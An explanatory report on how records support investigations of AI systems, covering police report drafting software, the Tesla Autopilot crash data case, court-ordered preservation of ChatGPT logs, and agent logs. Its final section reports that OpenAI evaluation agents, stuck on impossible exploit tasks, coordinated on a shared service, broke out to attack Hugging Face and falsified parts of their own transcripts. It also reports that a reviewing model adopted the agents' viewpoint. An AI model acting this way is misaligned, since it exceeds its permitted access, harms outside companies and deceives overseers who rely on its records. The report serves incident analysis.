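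Now suppose the department has also kept the first draft and the transcript.

| Transcript | First draft | Where the "not" came from |
|---|---|---|
| "was going to pay" | "was going to pay" | An edit by the officer or someone after her |
| "was going to pay" | "was not going to pay" | The language model or the officer's notes |
| "was not going to pay" | "was not going to pay" | Most likely the speech recognition |

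If the first draft has the man's words right, the officer can't blame the AI. This is the case that California's law handles best.

If the transcript already contains the "not", the speech recognition probably misheard him. The officer should have caught the mistake, but she may not have been able to play the recording. Axon says that, by default, a new user role can read transcripts and generate drafts but can't play recordings. An officer in such a role could compare the draft with the transcript, find that they match, and sign the report.

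The remaining case, where the transcript is right and the draft is wrong, is harder. The language model looks responsible, but the officer may have typed "said he wasn't going to pay" in her notes, which the model then worked into the draft. Draft One does not store those notes and logs only whether she supplied any. If she supplied none, the error came from the model. Otherwise, the lawyer can't tell where it came from, and the officer can blame the AI for a phrase she wrote herself.

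The statute doesn't clearly resolve whether it covers drafts that include the officer's notes. Such a draft is arguably not "produced solely by artificial intelligence", but the law also covers software that rewrites an officer's dictation, which suggests that lawmakers meant to include these drafts. Storing the notes with the draft would settle most of these cases at little cost.

The first draft can't replace the footage. If the footage has expired and the "not" appears in both the draft and the final report, a reviewer has no reason to doubt it. Even when the footage exists, somebody has to watch it. David Ferguson, who heads Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, told The Park Record that it would be unethical for a defence lawyer to take an AI-drafted report at face value. Lawyers would have to check basic details against the footage in more cases, and many public defenders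 are already overworked.

A department could do some of that work by checking a random sample. If anyone had saved the drafts, Palm Beach County's 3,000 reports would have been enough to estimate well how often Draft One got something wrong and how often officers corrected it. Californian departments can now collect what they need to do this. Outside researchers will mostly depend on departments to run the checks, because California exempts police reports from public-records requests, as EFF notes in its guide to obtaining them.

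## Crash data from a driver-assistance system

Police departments hold the footage their software uses to draft reports, so a defence lawyer knows whom to ask for it. After a crash involving a driver-assistance system, the fullest record of what the system detected may be on the carmaker's servers, and the carmaker could lose a lawsuit because of that record. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs didn't obtain the record until five and a half years after the crash.

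On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into two people standing beside it. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022.

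### The snapshot and its two copies

After a crash, a Tesla normally packs the relevant data into one compressed file, called a snapshot, and sends it wirelessly to the company. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla's servers unpack the file and store its parts separately. Tesla can then use them to make an augmented video showing what the system detected and was planning to do. A snapshot therefore contains both the inputs (the camera images and sensor readings) and the outputs (the objects the software identified and the path it chose), so an investigator can compare them.

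Electrek (2025), a news site that has been very critical of Tesla's conduct in the case, reports from the trial transcript that McGee's car uploaded its snapshot within about three minutes. The file included video and data from the car's internal network and event data recorder. Tesla's server acknowledged receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes this as standard practice for Teslas. The car's copy survived, as deleted files often do, but only someone who knew how to look for it could recover it.

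The police nearly found the snapshot that summer. Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two computers from the wreck to a Tesla service centre for a meeting that one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. One computer ran the car's central screen, and the other, the Autopilot unit, held the snapshot. A technician copied data from the screen's computer to a thumb drive and told Riso that the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the unit had transmitted data during the visit.

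In May 2023 the plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data and an augmented video. Tesla found footage from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. It had searched for the Autopilot unit's identification number and the trip number, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. It also pointed out that the police still had the car's computers.

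The plaintiffs were preparing to go to trial without the snapshot when they got the two computers back from the Highway Patrol in August 2024. They hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years extracting data from damaged Teslas. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it contained. The hacker objected because starting the unit could trigger a software update that overwrote the deleted file. The two sides eventually agreed that he could work from a forensic copy. In October he found the snapshot within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. He made an augmented video over the next few days. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

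### What the data showed

In the video played to the jury, the system detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian at about 116 feet. It plans a path straight through the parked Tahoe.

The car was travelling at 62 mph, or about 91 feet per second, so it detected the Tahoe roughly 1.9 seconds before impact and the pedestrian 1.3 seconds before. Hard braking from that speed takes very roughly 160 feet on a dry road. If the car had braked as soon as it detected the Tahoe, it might just have stopped in time, or at least have hit the Tahoe much more slowly. The plaintiffs also claimed that separate log data, which Tesla produced late, showed the car's radar picking up the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, which would have left nearly four seconds before impact.

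The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts that the two sides largely accepted before trial. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no warning about any of them and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the crash, showing a visual alert but giving no reason.

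Some of the records helped Tesla. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard had warned him that the cruise control would not brake. He agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, which was 11 seconds away at his speed. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that the company would "never think about hiding" the snapshot, because it proved that an attentive driver had time to react.

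The data showed what the system had detected, but it could not establish whether Autopilot was defective. The jury still had to decide what a reasonably safe system would have done in response. Alan Moore, one of the plaintiffs' experts, conceded that he had never conclusively said the emergency brakes should have activated. Tesla argued that no car sold in 2019 would have braked for an object outside its lane while the driver was pressing the accelerator.

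### Mistake or concealment

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the snapshot. They alleged that someone at the company had tried to delete it from the servers, that Tesla had steered the police away from it in 2019, and that the company had later tried to overwrite the copy in the car. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case in their favour as a punishment, or at least to rule that the car was defective.

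Tesla said it had searched diligently and honestly believed what it told the court. Smith told the Washington Post that the company had been "clumsy" and called the episode "the most ridiculous perfect storm you've ever heard".

In April 2025 Bloom refused both of the plaintiffs' requests. She found that Tesla had been negligent, but she was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence. The plaintiffs had the data by then, three months before the trial, so the only harm to their case was delay and expense. She ordered Tesla to pay all their reasonable costs of obtaining and testing the snapshot and the video. Because the data had been found, she did not need to apply the federal rule on lost electronic evidence.

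An engineer on the Autopilot team testified at trial that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database. This is hard to reconcile with Tesla's admission that it had the data all along. Someone may have deleted the packaged file or its index entry while the unpacked parts stayed on other servers, which would also explain why Tesla's searches failed. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why anyone would have deleted either one.

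Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* mistakenly states that the trial judge in this case sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. A different judge, Michael Robinson, issued that order in another wrongful death suit against Tesla, as Electrek reported in a separate article.

Even if Tesla made an honest mistake, nobody outside the company could have detected it without the wrecked car. If the Highway Patrol had scrapped the car's computers after closing its investigation, Tesla's statement that the car never sent a snapshot would probably have gone unchallenged. The plaintiffs' method may not work for later crashes. Greentheonly told the Post that Tesla has tightened access to its cars' data and he could not extract it after a similar accident today.

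### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33%. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) reports compensatory damages of $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share of these is about $19.5 million and $23.1 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so the company owes about $242.6 million in total. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

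It is unclear how much of this award came from the dispute over the data. Tesla (2025) complained in its post-trial motion that three witnesses had testified only about this dispute. By Tesla's account, after the jury had heard this evidence, Bloom ruled that it was irrelevant to punitive damages but refused to tell the jurors to disregard it. She also let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed Tesla knew Autopilot was defective. The motion quotes Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, as telling the press that the jury understood the punitive damages to be for a cover-up. That is her interpretation. The jury did not explain its reasons, and it could also have been punishing Tesla for how it designed and marketed Autopilot, which the plaintiffs attacked at length.

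If Tesla and Cummings are right about the jury, losing track of the snapshot cost the company far more than the legal fees Bloom had ordered it to pay. A manufacturer could respond by keeping better track of its crash data or, unless a rule prevented it, by recording less.

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, as did the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The Chamber still listed the case as pending in August. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, the three states want it to limit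 the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million.

### Event data recorders

Nearly all new American cars have an event data recorder, a small memory that is usually part of the airbag controller. Federal law doesn't require carmakers to install one, but if they do, Part 563 of the federal vehicle safety regulations specifies what it must record, in what format and how accurately.

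The rule requires the recorder to save about fifteen items. These include the car's speed, the position of the accelerator (or the engine throttle) and whether the brake was on, all recorded twice a second for the five seconds before the crash. They also include how sharply the speed changed during the impact, whether the driver was wearing a seat belt, and when the front airbags inflated. A December 2024 amendment extends the five seconds to 20 and raises the rate to ten readings a second. As published, it gave most manufacturers until September 2027 to comply.

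Manufacturers must also make sure that a tool for reading the recorder is commercially available. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belongs to the car's owner, or to the lessee if the car is leased. Anyone else generally needs that person's consent or a court order to access it, with exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and some research. The act covers data held in the recorder, but it doesn't clearly give the owner any right to a snapshot on the manufacturer's servers.

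These rules set the contents of the record before anyone knows who will be at fault in a crash, so a manufacturer can't decide afterwards that brake data wasn't worth saving. They also let the owner's expert read the recorder without the manufacturer's help.

But the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that wrote the rule in 2006, designed it mainly for studying crashes and airbags. The rule doesn't require cars to record camera images, radar readings, a list of detected objects, or even whether a driver-assistance system was on. On McGee's car, the required data would have shown a driver speeding towards a junction with his foot on the accelerator. Even twenty seconds of it would have contained nothing about the stop sign and pedestrian that the car had detected. A jury with only that record would have seen much of the evidence against McGee but hardly any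 about Autopilot.

### The recorder for automated driving

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver looks away. The European Union, the UK and Japan apply it, but the United States does not. Each car must carry a data storage system for automated driving, mainly to establish whether the driver or the system was in control.

The recorder saves a time-stamped entry whenever the driver switches the system on or off, the driver overrides it with the steering wheel or a pedal, or the system asks the driver to take over. It also logs emergency manoeuvres, serious faults and detected collisions. Each entry includes the reason for the event where one applies. Investigators must be able to identify the software version in use. The manufacturer must protect the data against tampering and make it readable through a standard port, even after a severe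 crash. When the memory fills up, new entries replace the oldest. Who may see the data depends on national law.

This recorder logs what the system did but not the inputs it received. An investigator could learn that the system was driving at 9:14 p.m. and began emergency braking a second later. The log wouldn't show whether the cameras had a clear view of the pedestrian or whether the software had mistaken her for a road sign.

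| | US event data recorder | UN Regulation 157 recorder | Tesla's snapshot and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and pedals | Yes | Only when a pedal overrides the system | Yes |
| Whether the system was on | Not required | Yes | Yes |
| Camera images | No | No | Yes |
| Objects detected | No | No | Yes |
| Where the data is kept | In the car | In the car | On Tesla's servers, with a deleted copy in the car |
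| Who controls access | The owner or lessee, subject to exceptions | Depends on national law | Tesla, unless a court intervenes |

Regulation 157 would not have applied to McGee's car even in Europe, because Autopilot requires the driver to keep watching the road. Storing camera footage also has practical drawbacks. Video takes up far more space than a list of events, and it shows pedestrians and other drivers who never agreed to be filmed. These drawbacks mostly apply to storing every journey. A car that saved only the half-minute before a serious crash would avoid most of the storage and much of the intrusion on privacy.

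### Federal crash reports

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems. The terms the agency set in June 2025 cover a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, inflated an airbag, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The company must report the crash within five days of learning about it. McGee's crash would have qualified, but it happened two years before the order.

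NHTSA publishes the reports as a spreadsheet that anyone can download. It lists details such as the model of car, the date, the type of road and the worst injury. It doesn't include video, sensor data or snapshots, although the agency can demand them from the manufacturer for an investigation.

Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate from the spreadsheet alone, because companies don't have to report how far people drove with the system on. Comparing manufacturers can also be misleading, because a company whose cars automatically send it data will learn about many crashes that a company without such data would miss, so its record will look worse.

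Manufacturers may also ask NHTSA to withhold from the public the software version, the written description of the crash, and whether the driver was using the system in the conditions it was designed for. Tesla has routinely done so for all three. The last item was central to *Benavides*. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use Autopilot's steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but McGee was able to activate it on a two-lane country road.

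## Chatbot conversations under a court preservation order

In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep even the ChatGPT conversations that users deleted, because newspapers suing the company for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence. OpenAI's records cover billions of conversations, many of them personal.

In a chatbot conversation, the user's prompt is the source record and the answer is the output. The stored conversations contain both, although the court papers call them "output logs".

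### Why the publishers wanted the logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on 27 December 2023, and other news organisations followed. They allege that OpenAI trained its models on their articles and that ChatGPT reproduces some of those articles in its answers.

A newspaper can use its own prompts to test whether ChatGPT's answers copy its articles, as the Times did. But in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the Times of manipulating its prompts to force ChatGPT to recite articles, and says people don't normally use it that way. If so, logs of real conversations are the best evidence of how often ordinary users received copied text. OpenAI's fair use defence also relies partly on the many other things people do with ChatGPT, so the logs matter to both sides.

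In May 2024, the publishers asked for logs related to their articles. They later alleged that OpenAI had been deleting a significant share of consumer conversations since the day the Times sued. OpenAI replied that it kept most conversations by default and that only a "fraction" was missing.

### The order of 13 May 2025

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. At a hearing in January 2025, she asked whether the company could instead set aside or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still hadn't told her whether it had done so or would do so. In *Order* (Wang, 2025), she then directed the company to start keeping all output logs that it would otherwise delete, and to store them separately. The order applied even when a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

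Two days later, OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that the deleted conversations would add nothing to the billions it still had. Wang denied the request in her second *Order* (2025), issued on 16 May. She gave a hypothetical example in which a user finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit, and deletes the conversations. Any sample of the remaining conversations would then understate the copying.

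The effect could be large. Suppose users delete one conversation in ten, and copied articles are ten times as common in the deleted conversations as in the rest. Checking only the retained conversations would then show about half the true rate. The ten-to-one ratio is invented, and most people probably delete chats for reasons unrelated to copyright. Wang invited both sides to suggest how to test whether the deleted and retained conversations differed.

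At a hearing on 27 May, the judge confirmed that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. She also said the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

In its June objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that the order forced it to break its promise to let users decide whether it kept their conversations. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they were infringing copyright. So the judges acted on a plausible suspicion, without evidence of what the deleted chats contained.

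### Users who tried to intervene

OpenAI defended its users' privacy, but it also had its own reasons to limit the evidence, so some users tried to speak for themselves. Law360's article *OpenAI* reports that on 16 May Jason Bramble, president of Spark Innovations, asked to join the case to oppose the order.

Another user, Aidan Hunt, told the court that he sometimes sent ChatGPT highly sensitive personal and commercial information. According to *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users*, Hunt complained that nobody had warned users that OpenAI was now keeping their deleted and anonymous chats. Wang denied his request and rejected his description of the order as mass surveillance.

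Her order required OpenAI to store the conversations but did not give the publishers or the government access to them. Hunt's complaint about the lack of warning was still reasonable, because someone who had typed a secret into ChatGPT in early May, expecting to delete it, could no longer have it erased.

### What OpenAI still holds

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended the duty by agreement and allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion as of 26 September. OpenAI must still keep what it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

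The agreement makes an exception for accounts linked to 89 website domains, many of them obscure news sites. OpenAI must keep preserving those accounts' conversations, wherever they come from. The document gives no reason, but the publishers may suspect such sites of using ChatGPT to rewrite their articles.

Lightcap (2025) says in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the remaining store holds data from April to September 2025. It starts before the order of 13 May, probably because OpenAI takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, so some chats deleted in April still existed on that date. Only a small legal and security team can open the store, and only to meet legal obligations, so researchers can't use it to measure how often ChatGPT gives wrong answers.

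### The sample of 20 million

For evidence, the publishers relied mainly on a separate collection drawn from conversations that OpenAI had kept regardless of the order. OpenAI compresses old conversations and stores them offline, where only a few details such as the date remain searchable. It said that finding every mention of the Times would require decompressing billions of files, so the two sides agreed to use a sample.

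In May 2025 the publishers proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers asked the court for 120 million, then accepted 20 million. In August they picked the conversations from a list of metadata. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the sample as a random selection of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with no business customers. OpenAI then spent more than two months unpacking the conversations and removing names, contact details, passwords and similar identifiers.

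The two sides then disagreed about who should search the sample. The publishers had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their claims, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. In its November objection, OpenAI (2025) offered to use search terms to find the relevant conversations and hand over only those. It would also look for n-grams, short runs of words that an answer shares with an article. It proposed using software to sort the remaining conversations by topic, so that the publishers could learn how people used ChatGPT without reading the conversations.

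Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample. In her November *Order* (2025), she wrote that the company had not explained why its removal of identifiers and the court's existing confidentiality order did not protect users well enough. She also cited another court's order that Anthropic, which makes Claude, produce a full sample of 5 million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, so the other court never had to weigh the same privacy objection.

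On 3 December, Wang refused to reconsider, reasoning that conversations that copied articles were relevant to the publishers' claims and the others to OpenAI's defence. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the safeguards she relied on were the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifiers, and the confidentiality order. Stein upheld her rulings on 5 January 2026. He could overturn them only if they were clearly wrong or contrary to law, and the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him as finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law".

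OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer people, but the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI's search. A search for matching words can miss an answer that closely paraphrases an article. Reading a few thousand of the rejected conversations wouldn't reveal these misses, because at a rate of one in 100,000 they would probably contain no copied articles. The publishers needed to run their own searches on the full sample, but not necessarily to read all of it. A court could have let their experts search all 20 million conversations on a secure computer and open only the matches.

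### Whether removing identifiers protects users

Wang treated the removal of identifiers as one of the main protections for users. In its December objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that she had misunderstood the process, which was not designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical details, finances or confidential source code.

People also identify themselves without giving a name. Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT to help her write to a lawyer. She says she is the only vet on a small island, her husband runs the school there, and she wants a divorce because he gambles. Even if software deletes the couple's names and the island's, anyone who knows them would still recognise them, and a stranger could probably find them by checking a few islands' websites.

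OpenAI cited a real case from 2006, when the internet company AOL released the searches of 650,000 users without their names and two Times reporters identified one user from her searches. The ChatGPT sample is safer in one respect, because it contains roughly one conversation in a thousand or fewer. Most users probably have none in it, and few have several that a reader could piece together. But a single long conversation like the vet's can be enough to identify someone.

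As with medical transcripts, stronger masking would protect people better but could hide the evidence. A reporter's byline is a person's name, so software that masks names will also mask bylines unless someone makes an exception. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* reports that the publishers allege billions of redactions hid bylines and the names of news outlets, which made the logs harder to search. The publishers also allege that OpenAI replaced the conversations' identification numbers with hashes, and that it deleted or swapped millions of the conversations they had picked. With the original numbers, the publishers could have checked whether they had received the right conversations.

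So removing identifiers only partly answers the privacy objection, and the limits on access probably protect users more. Only the publishers' outside lawyers and technical consultants may see the sample, and OpenAI says its controls are designed to stop them copying or printing irrelevant material. OpenAI argues this isn't enough, because users lose their privacy as soon as the other side can read their conversations. It cites a federal appeals court ruling that required a judge to limit disclosure of thousands of wiretapped phone calls to the relevant ones.

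OpenAI also complained of a double standard, since Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its own staff's AI conversations. The comparison is partly fair, but the Times had claimed a reporter's privilege over those logs, which most ChatGPT users can't claim.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes criticism of OpenAI from Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, who said that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data in the first place. If OpenAI hadn't collected it, however, the publishers would have had little evidence of what ordinary users saw.

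### Developments in 2026

After Stein's ruling, the publishers also sought sanctions and wanted OpenAI to retrieve and share potentially millions of deleted chats, Belanger (2026) reports in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*.

On 9 March, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that the logs predate OpenAI's filter to stop ChatGPT reciting protected text. So they are the best evidence of how often the unfiltered system copied articles. Wang put off a decision on sanctions.

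The publishers filed a new sanctions motion on 9 July, relying heavily on the testimony of Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI engineer. News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI misled the court about its ability to search its training data, and that it already had de-identified, searchable logs when it persuaded them to accept 20 million. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, puts this existing collection at about 78 million conversations and reports that the 20 million logs allegedly had so many redactions that the court considered them unusable.

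The Daily News's lawyer accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI did not immediately comment, but it has similarly accused the Times of secretly deleting evidence of the newspaper's use of OpenAI's models. Wang gave the two sides until 17 July to propose a schedule for further arguments on the motion (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times*, 2026).

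If the allegation about the 78 million conversations is true, much of the work on a new sample was unnecessary. The publishers could discover this only by questioning OpenAI's staff under oath. The families suing Tesla were in a similar position when the company told them it had no snapshot, but they could recover a copy from the wrecked car.

The copyright case is still undecided. Rijo (2026) reported on 2 November, in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, that the parties were waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could settle some or all of the claims without a trial.

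### What OpenAI keeps without a court order

OpenAI's normal retention periods depend on the product. The table shows the periods that Lightcap gave in 2025. The API lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software.

| Product | How long OpenAI keeps conversations | Did the preservation order cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Yes |
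| ChatGPT Team (later renamed Business) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | As long as the customer's administrators choose, then up to 30 days | No |
| API | 30 days in OpenAI's logs, and longer if the customer's settings require it | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | Not at all | No |

OpenAI may keep material beyond these periods if the law requires it or, for consumer chats, for security reasons. A user who deletes a chat therefore can't be sure that it will be gone in 30 days, as millions of people found in 2025. Ordinarily, the more likely problem is that a deleted chat is gone when the user needs it. Someone who follows bad medical advice from ChatGPT, deletes the chat and falls ill two months later will probably have no way to prove what the advice was.

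### When the provider keeps nothing

Under a zero data retention agreement, OpenAI does not log the prompts that a business customer sends or the answers it returns. The preservation order did not affect these conversations because OpenAI had no records of them to preserve. The agreement binds only OpenAI, however, so the customer can store the prompts and answers, which all pass through its own software.

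Suppose an insurer builds a chatbot this way, and the chatbot wrongly tells a policyholder that she is covered for floods. If the insurer saved the conversation, it can check the answer and sample its other conversations to estimate how often the chatbot makes this mistake. A regulator or court would have to get these records from the insurer, because OpenAI has none.

The policyholder may have a screenshot, but it shows only what she typed and what the chatbot answered. The full prompt probably also included the insurer's instructions and extracts from her policy. If the insurer supplied an extract from the wrong policy, the model may have answered correctly from that text, but the screenshot wouldn't show this.

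If the insurer kept nothing either, the screenshot may be the only evidence left. If the insurer's record differs from the screenshot, OpenAI has no copy to check them against. Zero data retention is sensible for a business that handles medical or financial secrets, because it removes one place from which they could leak. But the business then has to keep good records itself, and outsiders have to trust it not to alter them.

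In November 2025 OpenAI said it was developing client-side encryption for consumer chats, which would prevent even the company from reading them. It planned to have automated systems detect safety problems and pass only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of reviewers. An auditor would need the user's cooperation to read anything else. A court could still order OpenAI to keep the encrypted files, but the company couldn't search them for copied articles or other content.

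## Reconstructing an incident from AI agents' logs

In a chatbot conversation, a reader can check each answer against the prompt above it. An AI agent, which carries out a task by operating other software, may take thousands of steps between the request and the result. Most of what it reads during those steps comes from programs, web pages or other agents, and usually no person sees this input.

### What an agent's record contains

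Suppose an office manager asks an agent to reorder the usual amount of printer toner, and forty cartridges arrive when the office normally buys four. The record starts with the instructions, which are the developer's standing rules and the manager's request. The model then writes some reasoning and makes a tool call, a request for another program to act, in this case to look up the last order. The program returns a tool result. The agent then messages a second agent that handles the budget, gets its approval, places the order and updates a spreadsheet.

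If the tool result was 4, the model made the mistake. If it was 40, the fault is in the order database or in the code that passed the number on. Without the tool result, an investigator can't tell which happened or judge the later steps. The budget agent may have approved a number that matched the database, or it may have missed an obvious error. Each step's source record is usually the output of an earlier step, so one missing record weakens the account of every step after it.

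*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends storing the inputs and outputs of every component as well as those of the model. This includes the scaffolding, the ordinary code that assembles prompts and carries results between the model and its tools. In the paper's example, a programming agent fails to fix a bug because it does not receive all the error messages. To discover that, an investigator needs both what the tool produced and what reached the model.

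### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment and had to retrieve a hidden piece of text by exploiting a specified flaw. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

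Agents found that they could leave messages for each other on an internal service they all used to install software. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert that seemed unrelated led its staff to files the agents had stored with an outside service. The files included Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

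OpenAI had extensive records of the attack all along, but nobody there had recognised what they showed. By 27 June, its staff had traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.

### The records METR received

OpenAI then invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

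OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. It also gave them transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion.

To estimate how many transcripts were missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI later traced three more, then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack. The result suggested that the 285 transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

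For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators now traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had posted them, and six more to a likely author. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The investigators could run this test because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. With the transcripts alone, they couldn't have measured how much was missing. The additional material also changed the findings, because they didn't learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

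The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 tests against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours, in a stretch with few clock readings. Storing a time with each action would have made these estimates unnecessary.

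### AI models as readers

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or fragments of words). At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a human. The model rated what it found, and the investigators read selected passages themselves.

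METR reports that this was unreliable. The model once left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, the model suggested that the first summary may have been too harsh.

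GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators didn't catch it lying about what it read, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They could have partly checked for this by having another company's model read some of the transcripts, although OpenAI would have had to let those transcripts leave its control.

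### Scale and motive

METR found that about 1,200 agents communicated on the board and about 700 took part in the attack. An AI model produced the count of 700, which includes agents that only helped prepare, for instance by looking for exposed credentials. The attack involved more than a few unusual runs. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90% joined in.

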